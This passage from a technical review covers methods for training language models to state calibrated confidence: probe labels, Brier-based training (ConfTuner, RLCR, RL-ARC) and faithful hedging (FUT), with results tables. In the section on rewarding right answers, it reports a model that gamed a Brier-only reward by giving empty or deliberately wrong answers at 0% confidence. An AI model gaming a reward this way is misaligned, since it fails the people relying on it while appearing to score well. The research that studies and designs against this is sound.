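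The spread is the standard deviation of stated confidence when only the order changes, after subtracting the variation expected from sampling. The original model's spread is small because it states about 90% confidence for almost everything. Accuracy labels made confidence unstable even across repeated replies to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.198, compared with 0.088 for probe labels. Accuracy labels also made calibration slightly worse than before training, although they improved the ranking. Ministral showed much the same pattern in a single run, with an ECE on MMLU of 0.117 before training, 0.113 with accuracy labels and 0.027 with probe labels.

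### Why the less accurate label teaches better

Probe labels estimate a model's accuracy less well than empirical accuracy does, so better estimates don't explain their advantage as training labels. Xi and colleagues split the 20 traces for each training question into halves. They made a label from one half, compared it with the share of right answers in the other half, and subtracted the error due to chance in that share. With ten traces from Qwen on TriviaQA, the typical error (the root mean square) was 0.077 for empirical accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score. On MMLU, the errors were 0.066 and 0.255.

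With a single trace, a right-or-wrong grade (0.239) and a probe score (0.229) gave similar results on TriviaQA. Adding traces removes chance errors from the accuracy estimate but does little for the probe, because most of the probe's error is bias that stays the same from trace to trace.

The two kinds of label differ in how they rank the traces and in how their values are spread. Empirical accuracy was at least 95% for 57.5% of Qwen's training questions, but the average probe score was that high for only 41.6%. To separate these differences, Xi and colleagues reassigned the probe's values to the traces in order of accuracy label, so that the trace with the highest accuracy label got the highest probe value. They also did the reverse, assigning the accuracy values in order of probe score.

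| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Correlation with own training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.920 |

Out of domain, the probe's ranking alone achieved 72% of the reduction in ECE, and its values alone achieved none. On TriviaQA, the values mattered more, presumably because a range of numbers that suits the training questions also suits test questions from the same source.

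The probe's ranking raised out-of-domain AUROC by 0.014, and adding its values raised it by a further 0.024. Swapping the values doesn't preserve all of the order, though Xi and colleagues say that it does and so can't change what a model is able to learn. More than half of the accuracy values are close to 100%, so many traces that the probe had ranked one above another end up with the same or nearly the same label.

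Xi and colleagues attribute the advantage of the probe's ranking to what a model can learn. A probe score is computed from a hidden state, so a model with similar hidden states can learn to produce it for new questions. Empirical accuracy varies partly for reasons that the hidden states don't reflect. Suppose a model has learned a falsehood so thoroughly that its hidden state looks the same as for a fact it knows. The accuracy label for that question is close to 0. To fit it, the model can memorize the label or lower its confidence on all answers with similar hidden states, including correct ones, but neither helps on new questions.

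The last column of the table supports this. It shows how closely the trained model's confidence on 1,000 training questions followed the labels it had trained on. The correlation was higher when the labels used the probe's ranking, whichever set of values they used. On the 104 of these questions that the original model almost never got right, confidence differed from the label by 0.27 on average for the model trained on accuracy labels and by 0.14 for the model trained on probe labels. Labels computed from hidden states should be easier for a model to fit in any case, so this doesn't prove that ease of fitting is why they work on new questions.

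Xi and colleagues looked at the 20% of TriviaQA test questions where consistency and the probe score disagreed most. On these questions, the stated confidence of the model trained on consistency labels differed from the consistency of the answers by 0.415 on average, but from the probe score by only 0.126, even though the probe score wasn't used in its training. The model seems to have learned only the part of its labels that resembled the probe's signal.

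The out-of-domain gain came almost entirely from questions that Qwen almost never answers correctly. These made up 56% of the test questions and accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the accuracy ranking and the probe ranking (both with accuracy values). On these questions, the model trained on the accuracy ranking stated 29% confidence on average, and the model trained on the probe ranking stated 18%. The accuracy ranking was slightly better on questions that Qwen usually gets right. Training on the probe ranking therefore mainly taught the model to state low confidence on questions it had almost no chance of getting right. A model can do that by recognising an unfamiliar subject, without checking its answer.

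Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar limit on what training can teach. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete factual statements, then blocked the attention links from the subject of each statement to see how much the output depended on it. Some errors depended on the subject as strongly as right answers did. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him. Other errors were closer to guesses, made when the model knew little about the subject. Training a model to refuse instead of guessing worked in 82% of such cases, but training it to refuse instead of making errors like the Chicago one worked in only 33%, because the hidden states for those errors overlap with those for right answers.

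Refusing is a different behaviour from stating a number, so this independently supports the idea that hidden states limit what fine-tuning can teach. Xi and colleagues' evidence is narrower. They ran the swap only on Qwen and describe the result as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of it.

### Choosing between answers to one question

Even a well-calibrated probe mostly can't pick out the right answer when a model gives several different ones. Xi and colleagues took the 1,019 test questions to which Qwen had given both right and wrong answers, and compared only answers to the same question. The probe's AUROC was 0.650. On TriviaQA it was 0.743, but 0.948 when the comparison included answers to different questions. Scoring each answer by how many of the others agreed with it did about as well for Qwen (0.637) and better for Ministral (0.669, against the probe's 0.637).

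If Qwen answered York in some traces and Glasgow in others, the probe would thus be only somewhat more likely than a coin toss to favour Glasgow. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest probe score, 77.8% were right. Keeping the most common answer gave 77.1%. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions, so both methods fell more than 10 percentage points short of a perfect selector.

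The cause may be that Xi and colleagues fitted their probe on ordinary traces. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a sample of a model's ordinary answers consists mostly of right answers to questions it knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't. A probe can do well on such a sample by detecting whether the model knows the answer, without judging the particular answer it gave. *Inside-Out* therefore fits its probe only on questions where the model's most probable answer is right, and takes its wrong answers from the model's own responses to those questions.

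The training set also gave the models little chance to learn this distinction. It contained only one trace per question, chosen for a probe score near the question's average, so the models never trained on a right and a wrong answer to the same question with different labels. After training, picking Qwen's most confident answer out of 16 gave 77.8% accuracy on TriviaQA, slightly worse than the 78.6% from an unweighted majority vote. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 79.1%.

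Another check adds up the confidence Qwen gives to mutually exclusive answers across traces. If it gives York 85% in one trace and Glasgow 80% in another, its confidences are incoherent because they total more than 100%. The original model's total averaged 229%. Training on probe labels reduced this to 138%, a large improvement, but the model was still overconfident.

### Answers that are wrong every time

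In the MMLU test, Xi and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same in all four orders of the options.

| Average confidence on MMLU, Qwen3-14B | Same right answer in every order | Answer changes with the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Probe on the original model | 91% | 57% | 67% |
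| Accuracy labels | 92% | 51% | 65% |
| Probe labels | 91% | 62% | 69% |

The models were right 42–45% of the time when their answer changed with the order, and 4–7% of the time when they kept the same wrong answer. The probe and both trained models nevertheless gave higher confidence to the wrong answers that stayed the same than to the answers that changed. Xi and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor a model trained on it detects confident misconceptions.

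That claim is slightly too strong. Any imperfect confidence score will look too high on answers selected for being wrong, and a user can't select them in advance. The probe also gave these answers 67%, compared with 91% for right answers that stayed the same, so it partly separates the two groups. But most users would accept an answer with 67% confidence, and training didn't lower that figure.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same partial weakness in other models. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. On science questions, a small neural network applied to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states separated other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.925, but self-consistent errors with only 0.792. The AUROC of a method based on agreement between answers fell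 from 0.882 to 0.461, which is worse than chance. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that agreement between answers does not provide.

Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors, so Tan and colleagues added a second classifier that read another model's hidden states for the same answer. This raised the AUROC for Llama from 0.792 to 0.866. Labels from the two classifiers combined would be more accurate, but if Xi and colleagues are right about what a model can learn, Llama couldn't learn the part that depends on information found only in the other model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues rejected an external judge as a source of labels for a similar reason.

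The weakness may matter more for reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.650 to 0.771. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so this doesn't mean the models had more misconceptions overall, but they repeated the remaining errors more often.

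These errors are also likely to concern familiar subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' data, errors driven by strong associations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Probe labels help most with obscure questions that a model can't answer, and users are probably already wary of its answers to those.

### Whether the number matches the model's own state

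The probe read the hidden states of the original Qwen3-14B, but the trained model started from a different checkpoint, and training then changed all its weights. Showing that the trained model's confidence matches its internal state would require examining its own hidden states. Xi and colleagues compared its confidence only with the probe on the original model, and they acknowledge that their account of learning assumes the two models share the relevant information.

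The trained model follows that probe closely. Its stated confidence on TriviaQA, averaged by question, had a correlation of 0.913 with the probe score and 0.771 with the original model's stated confidence. Out-of-domain, the correlation with the probe ranged from 0.762 on SimpleQA to 0.895 on EntityQuestions. Stated confidence changed most where the original model had been most overconfident. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where the original model's stated confidence was lowest, that confidence averaged 68%, while accuracy was 14% and the probe's average score was 19%. The trained model stated 30% on these questions. On easy questions it was as confident as the original, so training didn't lower confidence uniformly.

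A high correlation between averages could still arise if both the probe and the trained model respond to how hard a question is. Comparing starting checkpoints gives only weak evidence about whether the trained model uses the same internal states as the probe. If it had to use exactly those states, starting from the instruction-tuned checkpoint should have worked better, since the probe was fitted on that model. It worked slightly worse out-of-domain, with an ECE of 0.135 compared with 0.113 for the other checkpoint. However, the two checkpoints share their pretraining, so they may represent the relevant information similarly.

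Xi and colleagues also tested Qwen, without any further training, on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Surprisingly, the model trained on the probe's scores for trivia answers was much better calibrated there than the probe itself. The probe, which was fitted on TriviaQA, still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Since 94% of the answers it scored were right, its scores must have been far too low. The trained model's ECE on the same problems was only 0.053. Its AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.718 for a model trained without relabelling.

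The low ECE isn't much of an achievement, because the trained model solved 90% of the problems and could have matched it by always stating about 90%. But it does show that the model's stated confidence had diverged from the probe's scores. The ranking carried over to mathematics without the faulty scale. The trained model may combine the probe's signal with a general expectation of doing well at mathematics, or its hidden states on these problems may differ from the original model's. Fitting a new probe to the trained model's hidden states could help distinguish these explanations, especially on answers where the new and old probes disagree.

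## Training with scoring rules instead of confidence labels

Empirical accuracy, answer consistency and probe scores are all estimates, so a model that learns to copy them also copies their errors. A scoring rule needs no confidence label because it computes a score from the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right. Training then improves that score. For example, when Qwen3-14B incorrectly answered York with 85% confidence, its Brier loss was 0.85² = 0.7225. Unlike probe labels, this method needs a grade for every training answer.

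### Why an accurate report scores best

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The p(1 − p) term doesn't depend on the reported confidence q, and the (q − p)² term is zero only when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.0625 + 0.21 = 0.2725 for reporting 0.95. Reporting 0.45 has the same expected penalty as reporting 0.95, because the rule penalizes equal amounts of underconfidence and overconfidence equally. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

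Each answer is either right or wrong, so the probability p that it is right depends on what information is available. If a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, the best confidence it can report for both is the share it gets right across the two kinds combined.

### ConfTuner

A language model doesn't output q directly. It assigns a probability to each number it could write next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, therefore calculate the Brier loss for every possible number i and weight it by the model's probability P(i) of writing that number:

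loss = Σ P(i) · (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ConfTuner paper proves that the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels of 0 and 100 instead teaches the model to give "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3 when its answers are right 70% of the time. Under ConfTuner's formula, the expected loss is then 0.42, compared with 0.21 for always writing "70".

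Li and colleagues trained three models with LoRA on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They needed only one answer per question, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows each metric before and after training, with averages over four other datasets.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
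|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Qwen remained very overconfident even on HotpotQA, where it got 29% of answers right. The proof identifies the best possible report but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Li and colleagues note that data, architecture and optimization also matter. Accuracy mostly fell by three points or less. The largest drop was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Ministral fell from 67.7% to 62.0%.

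### Rewarding right answers as well

ConfTuner is designed to train the confidence without changing the answer. Reinforcement learning, which samples a model's outputs and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, can train the reasoning, the answer and the confidence together. But the Brier score would be a bad reward by itself. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the best possible loss, 0, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right and 70% confidence has an expected loss of 0.21. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so both its accuracy and its ECE were zero.

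Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds 1 for a right answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and accurately reporting the chance that it is. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct now earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

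The argument depends on the Brier loss being bounded, meaning that it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its loss of −log(1 − q) on a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1. If it replaces the Brier loss in the reward, the expected reward for an accurate report is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Suppose the reward is a bonus of 1 for a right answer minus the log loss on the stated confidence. A model that has a chance p of being right, and states p as its confidence, has an expected reward of about 0.09 at p = 0.7 but −0.31 at p = 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, which is higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but can't remove it. With the Brier loss, a bonus of 1 is the smallest that removes the incentive to answer wrongly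 on purpose. With a bonus of 0.5, the incentive would remain whenever the chance of being right was below 50%.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic and Brier scores on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next. The model could instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it did so nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version, with an accuracy of 59.5% against 62.1%.

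Another solution is to keep the answer out of the training objective. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with the logarithmic score. The model first generates its answer, and training then treats that answer as a fixed input and adjusts only the confidence. The method also keeps q slightly away from 0 and 1 when calculating the reward, which caps the loss.

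### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and finally its confidence. For each question, the training algorithm, GRPO, sampled 32 responses and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

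One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model trained with a scoring rule made up a name, wrote that the person wasn't well known in oceanography, and gave 25% confidence. A model trained only on correctness gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
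|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, rated by a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which had an AUROC of just 0.55 on HotpotQA. But their probe used only the final layer, and the best probes in other experiments used middle layers. The result therefore doesn't show that a scoring rule works better than a good probe.

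The average ECE on the other datasets combines errors in opposite directions. RLCR's confidence was mostly too high on SimpleQA, where 12% of its answers were right and its ECE was 0.34. It was mostly too low on CommonsenseQA, where 91% were right and its ECE was 0.30. Using RLCR's accuracy on each dataset as the confidence for every answer would have given better Brier scores on both (0.11 instead of 0.24 on SimpleQA, and 0.08 instead of 0.17 on CommonsenseQA). RLCR beat this baseline on TriviaQA, where its accuracy of 61% was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. The model had apparently learned a range of confidence that suited questions of medium difficulty.

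In a second experiment, the researchers trained on mathematics. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward alone, but the separate classifier ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR matched the classifier's ranking when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses of its solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model's accuracy outside mathematics then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, because it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

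RLCR lowered in-domain accuracy by less than one point in both experiments, compared with rewarding correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found larger losses on mathematics, of 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Models may learn less from hard questions under RLCR. If a calibrated model's chance p of a right answer rises from 0 to 10%, its expected RLCR reward, p², rises by only 0.01, while the expected reward for correctness alone rises by 0.1.

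### When the confidence doesn't move

Xi and colleagues used an RLCR-style reward in the lightly tuned runs that left Qwen3-14B's stated confidence above 90%. In the longest run (437 steps), mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. ECE varied between 0.12 and 0.22 only because accuracy varied. Xi and colleagues conclude only that calibration didn't emerge easily in their setting. The reward's Brier score can't have been the obstacle, since ConfTuner also uses it and worked on the same model.

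Wang and colleagues trace such failures to a shortage of low numbers to reward. Before reinforcement learning, three reasoning models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The researchers also showed that the gradient for a confidence value c, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards stating it, is

π(c) · (u(c) − ū)

where π(c) is the probability of stating c, u(c) is its expected reward and ū is the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. The expected losses are 0.6325 and 0.21, so 30% is by far the better report, but the push towards it is only 0.004. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong. And with 32 samples, nearly three-quarters of groups would contain no report of 30%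 at all.

ConfTuner's loss has a gradient of the same form, so a model that almost never states low numbers will also be slow to learn to state them with ConfTuner. But ConfTuner calculates the loss for all the numbers at once, so the model can learn about a rare number without first stating it.

Wang and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning the model on their balanced accuracy labels, so that it uses the whole scale, and then applying reinforcement learning. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics.

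| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Labels only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Labels, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Outside mathematics, training on the labels alone had worsened ranking, and RLCR more than reversed that loss. Starting with the labels also improved both metrics for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. The paper reports that AUROC failed to rise during training with RLCR by itself, yet on the mathematics test sets it was 0.105 higher than before.

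### Two changes to the reward

Lee and Lee tried to reduce both the accuracy loss and the remaining overconfidence. In their method, RL-ARC, the model states its confidence in its answer, q, and in its reasoning, r. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty of λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right or λ₂r² if it is wrong. Lee and Lee intended this to make the model confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

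With both penalties, the best report is no longer p. If both weights are 1, the best q is p / (1 + p(1 − p)), so the model should state 58% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. This encourages understatement, which can improve calibration when a model is overconfident. RL-ARC gave Qwen2.5-7B an out-of-domain ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, but AUROC was 0.54 with both methods, as expected if confidence had simply fallen overall. For Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Either penalty alone leaves the best report at p, and using only the penalty for wrong answers gave Qwen2.5-7B an ECE of 0.15, so the improvement in calibration doesn't depend on the bias. RL-ARC also recovered 4.6 of the 7.4 points of accuracy that the Llama model had lost with RLCR.

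He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, do without a stated number. The user puts a required accuracy t in the prompt, and the model either answers or abstains. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). The expected reward for answering is

(p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.4 on average at a target of 50% but loses 2 at a target of 90%.

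In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the target had not affected the model's behavior. He and colleagues trace this to GRPO, which usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, their rewards become +1 and −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. Removing the division, as Damani and colleagues had also done, preserves the difference. But the penalty grows without limit as the target t approaches 1, so without the division a few high targets can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore gradually rescale the rewards until they are multiplied by 1 − t. This caps the penalty at 1 without changing when the model should answer to maximize its expected reward.

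If a model answers whenever its confidence q exceeds the target, the method's reward on this final scale, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, is exactly half of what RLCR would give the model for reporting q.

When He and colleagues raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

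### Any feature that predicts correctness

A scoring rule depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so it rewards a model for using any feature that predicts correctness. A model asked who won the Jerlov Award might detect that it had failed to recall the winner, or it might have learned that it usually gets questions about minor awards wrong. If it states 25% in both cases, it gets the same reward. Probe labels are at least calculated from the model's hidden states, though the probe may itself be detecting the difficulty of the question.

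Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states, so it must have relied on the questions and answers rather than GPT-4o's internal signals of correctness.

Even when Llama rated its own answers, much of the improvement from ConfTuner remained if the model stated its confidence before answering. The ConfTuner version had an average AUROC of 0.674 when it stated its confidence after answering and 0.643 when it did so before, compared with 0.592 for the original model after answering. Llama may already have begun to work out the answer internally, or it may have detected which questions were hard.

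RLCR's advantage over the separate classifier is harder to interpret. The classifier, which read the question and the written solution, ranked answers almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but did much worse on other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLCR model may benefit from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer, that its written analysis may help, or that it may learn more robustly because its confidence must keep adapting as its accuracy improves. Only the first explanation requires the model to use internal information that the classifier lacks. Since the classifier started from the same pretrained model, even clearly beating it wouldn't show how RLCR compares with an independent observer.

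## Training a model to report its own consistency

Answer consistency can be measured without grading every training answer, as scoring rules require. When Xi and colleagues used consistency as a substitute for accuracy, it worked less well than probe scores. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead treat consistency itself as what the model should express. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), trains a model to hedge each answer according to how much its answers to the same question vary, whether or not they are right.

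### From ten answers to a hedge

Eikema and colleagues applied FUT to three instruction-tuned models, OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 13B and Tülu3 8B. Each model answered 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. A small language model then compared each answer with the other nine, and the confidence in an answer was the share that didn't contradict it:

C = 1 − (contradicting answers / 9)

Suppose a model is asked ten times which UK city was the first European City of Culture, and it answers York six times and Glasgow four times. Each York answer agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 56%. Each Glasgow answer agrees with three, so its confidence is 33%.

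The next step turns these numbers into phrases, using a published review of how people interpret words for probability. York's number becomes "likely", which covers 55% to 70%, and Glasgow's becomes "somewhat doubtful", which covers 30% to 40%. Anything above 90% is "certain", and anything up to 10% is "impossible". In the version called FUT-interweave, another language model rewrites the answer to include the phrase. FUT-postfix leaves the answer unchanged and adds a short sentence, such as "It is likely."

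Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers. The examples include less common answers as well as the most common one, so that the model learns to hedge each answer without changing how often it gives that answer. To preserve these frequencies, they sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, since a lower temperature would have made the model look more consistent than it is. They also balanced the examples across ten confidence levels, which could have changed the proportions of the answers somewhat.

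### What the cMFG score measures

The faithfulness formula from Yona and colleagues extends to answers that make several claims by averaging over them:

F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |D − C|

Here n is the number of claims and D is decisiveness, or how sure the wording sounds. If the model states York without hedging, D is 1 and F is 0.56. If it says "likely York" and a reader takes "likely" to mean about 62%, F is 0.94. Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge decisiveness and contradictions. Its decisiveness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own on 100 answers, and it judged 92 of 100 possible contradictions correctly.

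The conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG, weights confidence levels equally. To compute it, one sorts answers into ten bins by C, averages F within each bin, and averages the ten results. Yona and colleagues wrote in 2026 that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Hedges unrelated to confidence score 0.5 only if the wording is always extreme. A model that gave every answer the same decisiveness d would have a cMFG of about

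0.5 + d(1 − d)

Uninformative hedges can therefore score up to 0.75, the score for hedging everything at 50%.

### How far the hedges follow consistency

| Model and questions | Original | Asked to hedge | FUT-interweave | FUT-postfix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B, PopQA | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
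| OLMo2 13B, NQ | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Prompting models to hedge helped only a little. Gani and colleagues found that prompts designed to improve faithfulness don't carry over to reasoning models, and that reasoning training alone doesn't improve faithfulness either.

OLMo2 13B's score of 0.78 is barely above what a model would get by calling every answer "possible". But OLMo2 called 54% of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible" and spread the rest over the other phrases. If it had used each phrase equally often but at random, its cMFG would have been only about 0.63, so its hedges do follow its consistency, though imperfectly.

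The best result, 0.81 on PopQA, needs the same correction. It came from a version of OLMo2 13B that Eikema and colleagues trained with extra layers to predict a number instead of writing a phrase. This version never predicted more than 80%, and its predictions would still have scored about 0.70 if shuffled at random, so part of its lead comes from avoiding extremes. Its predictions were often too low for answers that the model gave consistently.

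FUT's gains persisted when the researchers replaced the phrases with a different set (0.80) and when they sampled answers instead of taking the most probable one (0.76). The transfer to NQ and TriviaQA is a limited test of generalization because both datasets, like the training dataset, consist of short factual questions. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't strictly out-of-domain.

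The trained model's replies can also sound strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo2 13B replied that it was unlikely Bryan Elsley was the director, which sounds more like a denial than an uncertain answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, criticise FUT's sentence templates as unnatural and repetitive.

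### Whether the answers changed

FUT lowered OLMo2 13B's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and version (the paper's text gives 0.5 to 3.6). The largest loss was on NQ, from 44.7% to 41.1%. The loss was 1.8 to 6.9 points when compared with the original model prompted to hedge, because the hedging prompt raised accuracy. The grading may have favoured that prompt, since it counted any reply that contained the right answer, even if the reply named several candidates or called the right answer impossible.

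Accuracy can stay the same while the answers change, so Eikema and colleagues also compared the distributions of answers. They sampled 20 answers to each PopQA question from OLMo2 13B before training and 20 after, and had a language model group the 40 by meaning. They then calculated the total variation distance between the two sets:

TVD = ½ Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of answers in each group before and after training. If York fell from 80% to 70% and Glasgow rose from 20% to 30%, the distance would be 0.1. Two sets of 20 from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. The distance after FUT was close to the baseline, and FUT-postfix moved the answers less than rewording the prompt did.

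This is decent evidence against a large shift, but the test couldn't easily detect a small one, because two samples from the same model already overlap little when it gives many different answers. The grouping was also imprecise, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match) on ten questions that the researchers grouped by hand. And they ran the test on PopQA, not on NQ, where accuracy fell most.

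### Ten answers that are all wrong

Eikema and colleagues argue that earlier training should determine which answers a model believes, and that FUT should only make the model express those beliefs faithfully. They write that training towards accuracy risks "injecting new task knowledge and potentially discarding the model's original beliefs".

An accuracy label does give the model new knowledge, since a label of 0% for York means that York is wrong. But accuracy training needn't change the answers. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed and trained only the confidence. FUT itself has side effects, as the loss on NQ shows.

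If a model answers York all ten times, FUT trains it to say that York is certainly right, even if York is wrong. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that such replies may mislead users.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with complete consistency, and 80 of its answers are right. On such questions, it could report its consistency, which is 100%, or its accuracy, which is 80%.

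| Report on all 100 answers | Faithfulness | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (its consistency) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 80% (its accuracy) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

No single report can be both faithful and calibrated here. Reporting 80% is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust the model in general, but it doesn't help them find the 20 wrong answers. Finding those requires information beyond how much the model's answers agree.

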